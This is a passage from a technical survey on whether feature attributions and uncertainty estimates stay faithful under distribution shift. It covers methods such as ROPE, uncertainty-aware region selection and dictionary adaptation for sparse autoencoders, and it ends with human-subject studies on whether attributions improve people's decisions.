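Recent measurements show that the circularity is a practical problem, though not a universal one. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout, the estimate that Mikriukov and colleagues used for neural networks. A network using it classified 93.6% of ordinary small photographs correctly, and its confidence was off by about 2 percentage points on average. On heavily corrupted versions, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and the gap grew to 25 points. An ensemble of separately trained networks did better. A gate only needs to rank inputs correctly from certain to uncertain, so it can still work with some miscalibration, but a threshold chosen on ordinary images would no longer mean the same thing on corrupted ones.

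The type of model can matter as much as the method. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on unusual pictures, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy score fell by about 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled. RT-DETR's score fell by about 69%, but its uncertainty barely changed. A gate based on uncertainty might therefore work with Faster R-CNN but would be almost useless with RT-DETR.

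*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) reports more encouraging results for large shifts, using networks that replace engineering simulations of cars. The familiar cars were fastbacks, and the unfamiliar ones were notchbacks, which differ slightly from fastbacks, and estate cars, which differ more. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar car receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

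| Uncertainty estimate | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, epistemic part | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Missing the notchbacks did little harm, since the Gaussian process's error rose by only about 5% on them. On estate cars, its error rose by 24% but its epistemic uncertainty rose by only 4%, so the uncertainty estimate greatly understated the problem.

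Uncertainty sometimes grows as inputs shift, as a gate requires. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble on signals from a simple quantum system driven at one strength and tested it at other strengths. Uncertainty almost always grew with distance from the training value, and the epistemic part was the most likely to grow. The shift was a smooth change in a single physical quantity, which is about as favourable as a shift can be.

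A fixed uncertainty threshold also doesn't carry over between methods. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared three methods on three shifted tabular datasets, and a different method gave the highest epistemic uncertainty on each dataset. The same threshold could therefore withhold most attributions with one method and hardly any with another.

One way to avoid this circularity is to judge the input without the classifier, for example by fitting a separate model of the training data and withholding attributions for inputs it finds improbable. Li and colleagues fitted such a model to the internal features of an image classifier. As they deliberately made the model cruder, it described ordinary images less well but became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A model's fit to the training data therefore doesn't show how well it will screen inputs,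 and choosing the right model requires examples of a shift that nobody has yet seen.

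## Can an attribution method be made to hold up under shift?

Withholding an attribution avoids giving the user a bad explanation but leaves them with none. Some researchers have instead tried to build explanations that hold up under shift.

### Preparing for the worst shift

LIME approximates a model $f$ near a single input. A simpler model $E$, such as a logistic regression, can also approximate $f$ across a whole dataset, with its weights as the feature scores. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which $E$ and $f$ give the same label. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) shows why high fidelity on ordinary data is not enough. Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, $f$ outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, and $E$ outputs "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. Fidelity is 100%, but $E$ attributes the label to the wrong feature.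 If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

Their method, ROPE, selects the explanation that does best under the worst shift in a set $\Delta$:

$$\min_E \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[\ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is the training distribution, $\ell$ measures the disagreement between $E$ and $f$, and $\delta$ moves every input by the same amount. In the set that Lakkaraju and colleagues chose, no feature may move by more than $\delta_{\max}$, and the movements of all features together may not exceed a fixed total. This objective is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which each input moves in its own worst direction:

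$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

When the explanation $E$ is a logistic regression, the algorithm uses adversarial training. At each training input, it uses the gradient to estimate which allowed shift $\delta$ would most increase the disagreement between $E$ and $f$, shifts the input by that $\delta$, and adjusts the weights of $E$ to agree better with $f$. Rule-based explanations have no gradient, so the algorithm tries a random sample of shifts and uses the one that causes the most disagreement.

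In the example, moving $x_2$ alone across zero changes $f$ but not $E$, so ROPE now penalizes the wrong explanation. Like baseline replacement, ROPE relies on unrealistic inputs to tell the two features apart.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of defendants released on bail, school students and hospital patients. They built each explanation on data from one state, school district or county, and measured its fidelity there and in another. These are the results for a five-layer neural network:

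| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

The single regression lost the least fidelity under shift, but its fidelity was low to begin with. On the shifted bail data, it agreed with the network less often than SHAP did (0.59 against 0.66). The version with several regressions, each covering one group of similar cases, was more successful because its fidelity matched LIME's before the shift and exceeded it afterward.

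The comparison is less favourable to ROPE than it looks, because LIME and SHAP normally compute a new explanation for each input. Here they explained a few representative training inputs, and each new input received the explanation of the nearest one. The table therefore shows that old explanations carry over poorly to new data, but not how faithful LIME would be if run on the shifted input itself.

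Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested ROPE on models with known weights. They trained logistic regressions on the original bail data and explained them using the shifted data. The average distance from the true weights was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME, where 0 would be a perfect match. Some of ROPE's remaining distance may be harmless, since doubling all the weights of a logistic regression leaves its labels unchanged.

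#### Controlled shifts

Tests on synthetic data varied one kind of shift at a time. Each dataset had 5,000 points and between 2 and 10 features, and the results are averages over 100 runs. When the correlations between features changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, while LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called MUSE lost considerably more. When the means or variances changed instead, ROPE was still the most robust, but LIME and SHAP came closer to it.

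The upper bound covers every dataset that can be made by moving each point separately within $\Delta$, and some of these datasets have different correlations. This explains the result for correlations, which is surprising at first because shifting every point by the same $\delta$ leaves correlations unchanged.

However, the labels were random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn. The published description of the data also can't be complete, because it gives every pair of features the same correlation, drawn from −1 to 1, and ten features cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/9.

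#### Why someone has to guess the shifts

A wider $\Delta$ allows for more shifts but can make the explanation less accurate, because a simple explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere. For example, suppose a model's output equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. We explain it with the straight line that has the smallest maximum error over the range we expect.

| Expected range | Best line | Largest error from 0 to 1 | Error at $x = 3$ |
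|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x$ | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 3 | $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 x$ | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first line matches the model exactly until the inputs shift. The second line always stays close to the model's output, but its slope of 1/3 is the wrong attribution at every input, because the model's slope is 1 before the bend and 0 after it.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general result about the problem. Suppose an explanation predicts almost as well as the true model on ordinary data, so that their average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, but in some region the explanation's average loss is at least $d$ higher. If a share $\lambda$ of the new data comes from that region and the rest looks as before, the explanation's excess loss is at least $\lambda d - \varepsilon_0$. With $d = 0.5$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.04.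 Some shift will therefore expose the weakness of any explanation that has such a region.

It can be hard to know in advance which shifted inputs an explanation will fit worst. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear model to imitate the network. The linear model's fit to the network ($R^2$) was about 0.65 in the middle range and about the same for the richest 10%, but only 0.29 for the poorest 10%. The network's own errors rose only slightly for the poorest group but by almost 80% for the richest. Someone who used the network's errors to decide where to guard the explanation would therefore have chosen the richest group instead of the poorest.

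### Avoiding regions that the network handles oddly

ROPE never looks at the shifted input before building the explanation. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, adjust the explanation to the image at hand. They build on methods that divide an image into regions and add them to the explanation one at a time, always choosing the region that most improves a total score. The score rewards regions that match the predicted class, add something new, and matter when the method removes them. It also rewards confidence, and Gupta and colleagues replace this last part with a measure of uncertainty:

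1. Add random noise to the network's weights. The noise is proportional to the spread of the weights in each layer, and grows if the input's internal features lie far from the training average.
2. Run the noisy network and compute the gradient of its output with respect to each layer's activations. Record the length (norm) of each gradient.
3. Repeat this several times and average, which gives a list $d$ with one number per layer.
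4. Measure how unusual the list is by its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for training images:

$$s = \sqrt{(d-\mu)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(d-\mu)}$$

5. Rescale the distances in the batch so that they run from 0 to 1, and subtract the result from 1 to get the confidence.

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training lists, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The Mahalanobis distance measures deviation relative to the usual variation. For example, suppose two layers have independent gradient norms with mean 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. If we ignore $\lambda$, the list (1.3, 1.5) is three standard deviations from the mean in the first layer and one in the second, so $s = \sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.2$.

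The rescaling in the last step discards the absolute size of the distances. Candidates with distances of 2, 3 and 4 receive confidences of 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do candidates with distances of 20, 30 and 40. The method can therefore rank regions against one another, but its confidence scores don't show whether all of them are far from the training data.

#### How much did explanations really get worse?

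Gupta and colleagues took a classifier trained on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and tested it on three kinds of shifted images: birds from another collection (NABirds), objects and scenes without animals from CIFAR-100, and distorted CUB photographs. The table gives insertion scores (higher is better) for the existing selection method and then for theirs, with two ways of dividing the image into regions, SEEDS and SLICO.

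| Images | SEEDS | SLICO |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.666 → 0.699 | 0.725 → 0.737 |
| NABirds | 0.450 → 0.511 | 0.523 → 0.556 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.322 → 0.355 | 0.311 → 0.349 |
| Distorted CUB | 0.320 → 0.331 | 0.368 → 0.380 |

They report that the insertion and deletion scores of existing methods drop by up to 40% under shift, but in this table the existing method's insertion scores drop by 28% to 57%.

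Deletion scores mostly fell too, and because lower is better for deletion, the explanations usually improved under shift by that measure. A loss of confidence would lower both scores. If every probability the model outputs were 40% lower, insertion and deletion would each fall by 40%, even with the same ranking of regions.

To see how far this could account for the results, we can compare how much of the existing method's CUB score remained on the shifted images:

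| | Insertion, SEEDS | Deletion, SEEDS | Insertion, SLICO | Deletion, SLICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 68% | 66% | 72% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 123% | 43% | 94% |
| Distorted CUB | 48% | 69% | 51% | 65% |

On NABirds the two scores fell by similar amounts, so lower confidence might explain nearly all of the change. On distorted photographs it might explain much of the change. On CIFAR-100 a uniform loss of confidence does not fit the results, but those images contain no birds, so it is unclear what a good explanation of the predicted species would look like.

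*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) gives an independent reason for suspicion. Across ten image classifiers, the correlation between a model's average confidence and its average deletion score was 0.88. Across individual images, it was 0.78 regardless of heatmap quality. The study advises against using insertion and deletion to compare models whose confidence differs, and the same reasoning applies to comparing one model's scores on two datasets. A random ranking of regions on each dataset would have helped separate the causes, but Gupta and colleagues' tables don't include one.

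#### Are the gains real?

The new method raised insertion scores by 6% to 14% on NABirds, 10% to 12% on CIFAR-100 and about 3% on distorted photographs. These comparisons used the same images, so the model's confidence cannot explain the difference. Deletion scores barely changed on the shifted images.

In object detection, however, the two measures gave conflicting results. With the GroundingDINO detector, insertion rose in all eight comparisons and roughly doubled on distorted photographs, but deletion got worse in seven, once going from 0.0035 to 0.0614. In those seven, removing the regions that the new method ranked highest did less damage than removing the old method's top regions.

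A possible reason is that the uncertainty term favours partial images that the network processes in a familiar way. Insertion also favours regions that quickly restore a recognisable picture. A region can help the network recognise an object on an otherwise blank image even if the network did not rely on that region in the full image. The classification gains are therefore modest evidence of better explanations, and the detection results are ambiguous.

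### Refitting an explainer to the new data

Both methods discussed so far score parts of the input. Researchers who study language models also attribute outputs to features inside the network. The explainer they use for this is itself a trained model that can become outdated.

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $h$ of one layer, a list of $d$ numbers, and rewrites them as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly all the entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one internal feature, which ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as "nationality". A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

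$$\hat h = Wz + b$$

Researchers call $W$ the dictionary, and its column $w_i$ is the direction that internal feature $i$ adds to the activations. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to one of the network's MLP layers and approximates that layer's output, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes. In both cases, the direct contribution of internal feature $i$ to the logit of a possible next word is $z_i\,(w_i \cdot u)$, where $u$ is the vector the network uses to score that word. This attributes the logit to internal features instead of input words.

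Sparse autoencoders learn from ordinary text, and there is evidence that they transfer unevenly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for internal features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found good ones for individual datasets, but their performance on other datasets varied. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

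#### The faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues, in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, trace part of the problem to geometry. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and those directions change when the text changes. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that carry the most activation on shifted text, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is the distance between them:

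$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

It ranges from 0 to $\sqrt{2r}$. With one direction each and an angle of $\theta$ between them, it is $\sqrt2\,\sin\theta$, or about 0.71 at 30°.

Two bounds connect the gap to other quantities. Let $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, which records how strongly the activations point in each direction. If the dictionary matches the main directions on ordinary text, then

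$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|_F$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$th and $(r+1)$th largest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{old}}$. The other bound concerns how much more of the activation is lost by projecting onto the dictionary's directions than onto the best $r$ directions:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{gap}}^2 \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta_{\text{gap}}^2$$

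Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$, and $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ is defined like $\gamma$. In the two-dimensional example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, both sides equal 0.75 at 30°, so the excess loss is exactly 0.75.

The condition for the first bound held only roughly. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.3. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the transcoder's gap was 5.9 on ordinary text and almost 10 on financial filings. The sparse autoencoder's gap was already 9.8 on ordinary text and rose only to 11.0 on the filings, so its dictionary matched the main directions poorly even before the shift.

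The name "faithfulness gap" also overstates what the gap measures. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ varies ten times as much as $h_2$, and the network's output depends only on $h_2$. With $r = 1$, a dictionary that represents only $h_1$ has a gap of 0 but captures nothing that affects the output.

#### Two steps without training

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) changes only the dictionary, in two steps that each have an exact formula. It keeps the encoder fixed, so each text still activates the same internal features with the same strengths.

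The first step rotates the dictionary into the main directions of the shifted activations. Many rotations would do this, and GAE uses the one that keeps the columns closest to where they were. The second step refits the dictionary so that it rebuilds the new activations better. It minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \|h_j - Wz_j - b\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\|(I-\hat\Pi_{\text{new}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\|W - \widetilde W\|_F^2$$

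where $\widetilde W$ is the rotated dictionary and $\hat\Pi_{\text{new}}$ is the estimate of $\Pi_{\text{new}}$. The second term discourages directions outside the new subspace, and the third discourages large departures from $\widetilde W$.

Lim and colleagues tested GAE on GPT-2 and on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. The shifted texts were web pages newer than the training data, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false answers. Their score, a form of comprehensiveness, is the fall in the next word's logit when the 32 most important internal features are removed, divided by the change when all internal features are removed. The table shows the original explainer's score, then GAE's.

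| Model and explainer | New web text | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 1.02 → 1.49 | 1.03 → 1.62 | 0.74 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 1.13 → 1.30 |
| Pythia, transcoder | 1.09 → 1.35 | 0.83 → 1.65 | 1.02 → 1.69 |
| Pythia, autoencoder | 1.54 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.95 | 1.43 → 1.89 |

GAE beat five alternatives, including training a new explainer on the shifted text, in 11 of the 12 settings. One run took under three seconds, not counting the search for a good configuration, while retraining took up to four hours. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the improvement was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794.

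#### Alignment is not faithfulness

The most informative experiment took the method apart, using GPT-2's transcoder and the adversarial prompts.

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

A small gap does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Rotation closed the gap completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left most of the gap but still achieved half of the full improvement.

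The rotation probably did harm because it confined the whole dictionary to 32 of the layer's 768 dimensions but left the strengths of the internal features unchanged. An internal feature could then add a direction that no longer suited it. Rotation isn't always harmful, since the GPT-2 autoencoder results in the previous table used rotation alone, but with 512 dimensions.

The scores also give reason to doubt that GAE repairs damage caused by the shift. On ordinary text, the original transcoders scored 1.01 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Pythia. They scored higher on shifted text in five of six cases, so by this measure the shift usually did no damage. GAE also raised the scores on ordinary text, to 1.11 and 0.82. It may simply be a good way to tune a dictionary to whatever text is used.

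Scores above 1 are also hard to interpret. If two internal features contribute +3 and −2 to a logit, their total is 1, and removing the first lowers the logit by 3, for a score of 3. A dictionary can therefore score well because its contributions are large and cancel out. Lim and colleagues also used comprehensiveness on held-out prompts to choose GAE's settings, which gives GAE an advantage on that measure even though the final test used different prompts.

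Their case study has a similar bias, because they used GAE's own results to choose which internal features to examine. For a prompt that should continue with "American", the three most important features contributed a total of −0.55 to nationality words before adaptation and +1.39 after it. In a fairer test, they chose the features using the original explainer, and the average for nationality words rose only from 1.31 to 1.39. Between 93% and 96% of the contributions to the three kinds of words tested kept their sign, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on the old labels.

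### What each method needs, and what it leaves unsolved

If a hospital installs a new scanner, ROPE's explanations can be used from the first scan, provided that someone correctly guessed the kind of change beforehand. Gupta and colleagues' method can also be used immediately, but it needs access to the network's weights and a record of its behaviour on training images. A method like GAE first needs data from the new scanner. The data can be unlabelled, but GAE's tests used about 2,000 prompts to estimate the new directions and more to choose the settings, so it suits a lasting change better than a single unusual case.

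If the hospital then retrains its model, it needs to rebuild all three explanations. Ozechi concludes this from the fraud study, arguing that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it.

Adapting the dictionary also cannot add what the encoder fails to detect. If new text contains an idea that no internal feature represents, GAE has to rebuild it from features that mean something else. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) suggests a check from a related problem, in which the language model itself changes. It compares a frozen autoencoder with one fine-tuned on the new activations. If fine-tuning removes the difference in performance, the dictionary was out of date. Otherwise, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary cannot undo. The system in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) stops using the internal features to adjust an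 image model's predictions when the autoencoder's reconstruction error is high.

Many internal features may be partly accidental even on familiar text, and rotating accidental features toward new data does not make them less arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that only transcoder features that closely match single neurons correspond reliably to something in the network, while the others vary more between training runs. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders also learn different features from different random seeds.

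The model's own behaviour can be just as arbitrary. ROPE could copy each thermometer model's formula exactly, so its explanations would stay correct when a sensor fails, but the model would still have learned that formula by chance.

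## When confidence misleads, do people decide better with an attribution?

An attribution can stay faithful under shift and still not help the person who reads it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) therefore judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. They prove that an attribution cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction.

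### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Suppose a doctor must choose an action $a$, such as whether to do a biopsy, without knowing the true state $s$, which is whether the patient has the disease. The utility $u(a,s)$ is the value of the result. If the doctor sees a signal $V$ before choosing, the highest average utility available is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

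An ideal reasoner works out the probability of each state from the signal and picks the best action, and $R_V$ averages the results over all signals. Let $X$ be the input, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $Z$ the attribution. Proposition 1 of the paper is then

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}$$

Software computes the attribution from the input and the prediction, so it adds no information for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Suppose 80% of patients with a particular scan and prediction have the disease. All of these patients get the same heatmap, so seeing it leaves the probability at 80%. If the method draws random samples, as LIME does, the heatmaps vary a little, but the variation is unrelated to the disease. By the same reasoning, even the prediction adds no information for an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees.

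This reasoner also knows how inputs and predictions relate to outcomes, including how often the model is right on each kind of input. Real users rarely know that, so they can learn something about the model from an attribution. For example, a user can't tell from a photograph of a husky and the label "wolf" that the classifier relies on snow, but a heatmap may show it. Under the proposition, attributions add no facts about the patient, so they can help only by helping people use the facts they have or understand the model better.

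Guo and colleagues suggest two ways an attribution could help people decide better. Someone may learn too little from a complicated input, such as an X-ray, and find a few attribution scores easier to relate to the outcome. Or someone may have reasonable beliefs but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time. That person can compare the highlighted features with the ones they would have used, and trust the prediction more if they match.

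To tell a good attribution from a bad one, a person needs some knowledge of how features and predictions relate to outcomes. Without it, they need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. But on shifted inputs, the model's stated probability may be wrong, and the person's knowledge usually dates from before the shift.

### A rule learned before the shift

Imagine a person who is right on 70% of cases when working alone. With the model's help, they accept its answer unless the attribution looks wrong, in which case they set the answer aside and decide for themselves. On ordinary cases, the attribution looks wrong for 80% of the model's wrong predictions and 10% of its correct ones. If the model is 90% accurate, the person's accuracy is

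$$0.9\,(0.9 + 0.1\times 0.7) + 0.1\,(0.8\times 0.7) = 0.929$$

The first term covers the cases the model gets right. The person accepts 90% of those answers and, working alone, gets 70% of the rest right. The second term covers the cases the model gets wrong, where the person is right only if the attribution looks suspicious and their own answer is correct. Always accepting the model's answer would give 90% accuracy, so the attribution adds 2.9 percentage points.

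Then the inputs shift and the model's accuracy falls to 60%, while the person working alone is still right on 70% of cases. If the model's stated confidence stays high, the person has no obvious reason to change the rule. Whether they keep using it then depends on how the attributions look.

| After the shift, the attribution looks wrong for | Accuracy with the old rule | Accuracy with the best rule |
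|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong and 10% of correct predictions | 80.6% | 80.6% (keep the old rule) |
| 10% of both | 61% | 70% (ignore the model) |
| 80% of both | 68% | 70% (ignore the model) |

In the first row, the attribution helps more than it did before the shift. Following the rule beats deciding alone by 10.6 points, because the model now makes many more mistakes to catch.

In the second row, the attribution no longer distinguishes right from wrong predictions. It doesn't help someone who knows this, because they would ignore the model and get 70%. Someone who keeps the old rule loses 9 points. This outcome is a concern because, according to the common-cause argument, the shift that makes confidence misleading can also spoil the explanation.

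The attributions in the third row are just as uninformative, but the old rule loses only 2 points, because they look odd and the person usually falls back on their own judgement. Most of the harm therefore comes from attributions that look normal. These may be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful to a model that extrapolates from sensible features.

The rule can still beat deciding alone when attributions become less informative. If they still look wrong for 10% of correct predictions, it does so as long as they look wrong for more than about 42% of incorrect predictions.

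All these figures assume that the person is right on 70% of cases whether or not the model is right. In practice, a blurred scan may be hard for both. Suppose the person gets 70% of ordinary cases right overall, but only 30% of those that the model gets wrong. The rule then yields 90.1% accuracy before the shift, hardly better than always accepting. With the same overlap in errors after the shift, even informative attributions would yield only 69.4%, slightly less than deciding alone.

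### Do attributions help when nothing has shifted?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this kind of overlap. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw some information about the model and then chose between their answer and the model's. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The test cases came from the same dataset as the training data, and the model was well calibrated.

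Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Seeing the confidence helped people decide when to trust the model but did not measurably improve their final answers. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so distrusting the model there gained them little.

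In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed Shapley values instead of confidence. Participants relied on the model about as much when it was unsure as when it was confident, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw these explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also favours confidence, because the model was calibrated. If shift had made the model confidently wrong, the same trust in high confidence would have led people to accept wrong predictions.

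Larger experiments have found benefits, but these may not come from the content of the attribution. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). In a second study, on the sentiment of product reviews, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 experimental results by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

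Random highlights probably helped by making people trust the model more. In the hotel study, the model was right about 87% of the time and people alone about 51%, so almost anything that increased trust would have improved the results. Zhang and colleagues note that the explanations in that study made people more willing to accept the model's answers whether or not they were correct. If a shift makes the model less accurate than people, the same effect would lower their accuracy on average.

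### Feeling surer without being right more often

Explanations can also affect how sure people are of their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 27 people who solved visual puzzles by working out which picture was missing from a grid. Participants answered each puzzle before any help, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either an occlusion heatmap or a written argument from a language model, and the results below combine the two.

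| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation led to a small but statistically significant rise in confidence, with no gain in accuracy.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people puzzles on which the model was right 60% of the time. People working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and people given heatmaps or written explanations did not do significantly better than those given the answer alone. But with only 20 people per group, a difference of a few points would probably have gone unnoticed.

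The researchers fixed the model's accuracy at 60% by choosing six puzzles it got right and four it got wrong. They did not introduce a shift in either experiment. The 60% figure happens to match the override example, but these participants were much less accurate than the model when working alone, so ignoring the model would have been a bad choice for them.

The result was very different in a third experiment, where eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a written explanation from a language model got 72.5%. The second group accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and replaced more of its wrong answers with right ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

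Explanations can therefore help people catch a model's mistakes, which rules out the most pessimistic reading of the other studies. But readers can check each step of a written argument against the question, while a feature attribution shown as a heatmap only indicates where to look. Written explanations also don't always help. On the visual puzzles, people who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the model's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

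### Decisions about unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested shifted inputs on three tasks. In the first two, participants used court records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography.

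Liu and colleagues trained the models for the court tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and used younger defendants as the shifted cases. They trained the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters and used shorter texts as the shifted cases. They chose these cut-offs to make the models' accuracy fall as much as possible. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten ordinary and ten shifted cases.

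| Task | Ordinary cases: person alone, model | Shifted cases: person alone, model |
|---|---|---|
| Release terms | 60.9%, 68.4% | 55.9%, 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0%, 65.5% | 54.5%, 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5%, 84.1% | 68.4%, 76.6% |

Some participants got no help. The others saw explanations during training, and some of them also saw explanations while making their decisions. The simplest explanation coloured each feature of a defendant, or the ten most important words of a biography, by its effect on the prediction. An interactive version also let participants change a defendant's age or delete a word and see how the prediction changed.

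On ordinary cases, people helped by the model did worse than the model alone in every task. On shifted cases, they still did significantly worse at identifying professions, but about as well as the model in the court tasks. The gap closed mostly because the model did worse on shifted cases. In the court tasks, no kind of explanation significantly changed people's accuracy on ordinary or shifted cases. In the profession task, participants who saw predictions and highlights while deciding were generally more accurate than those who didn't.

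In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong answers less often on shifted cases than on ordinary ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they noticed the shift, because the same was true of participants who never saw the model's answers. For that group, "agreement" only means that they happened to give the same answer as the model, so the explanations can't have caused the difference.

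Participants who saw predictions and highlights while deciding generally agreed with more of the model's wrong answers on shifted cases than those who saw neither. The highlights or the predictions could equally be the cause, and the study can't separate them because no group saw predictions alone. The study also doesn't recreate the worst case in the override example, because the models never became much less accurate than people. At worst, the release model was right on 55.0% of shifted cases and people on 55.9%.

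The models were linear, so each used the same weights for ordinary and shifted cases. The colours could therefore be faithful to a model without showing that its training data included no one that young.

Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study illustrate why an attribution can look wrong to someone. One participant rejected a prediction because the model treated drug offences as a sign of risk, although the participant considered them minor. Another questioned why a violent offence counted as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues think the second pattern may be real, perhaps because people facing serious charges are more careful. An attribution can therefore look wrong because the person's intuition is mistaken, and the person may then override a correct prediction.

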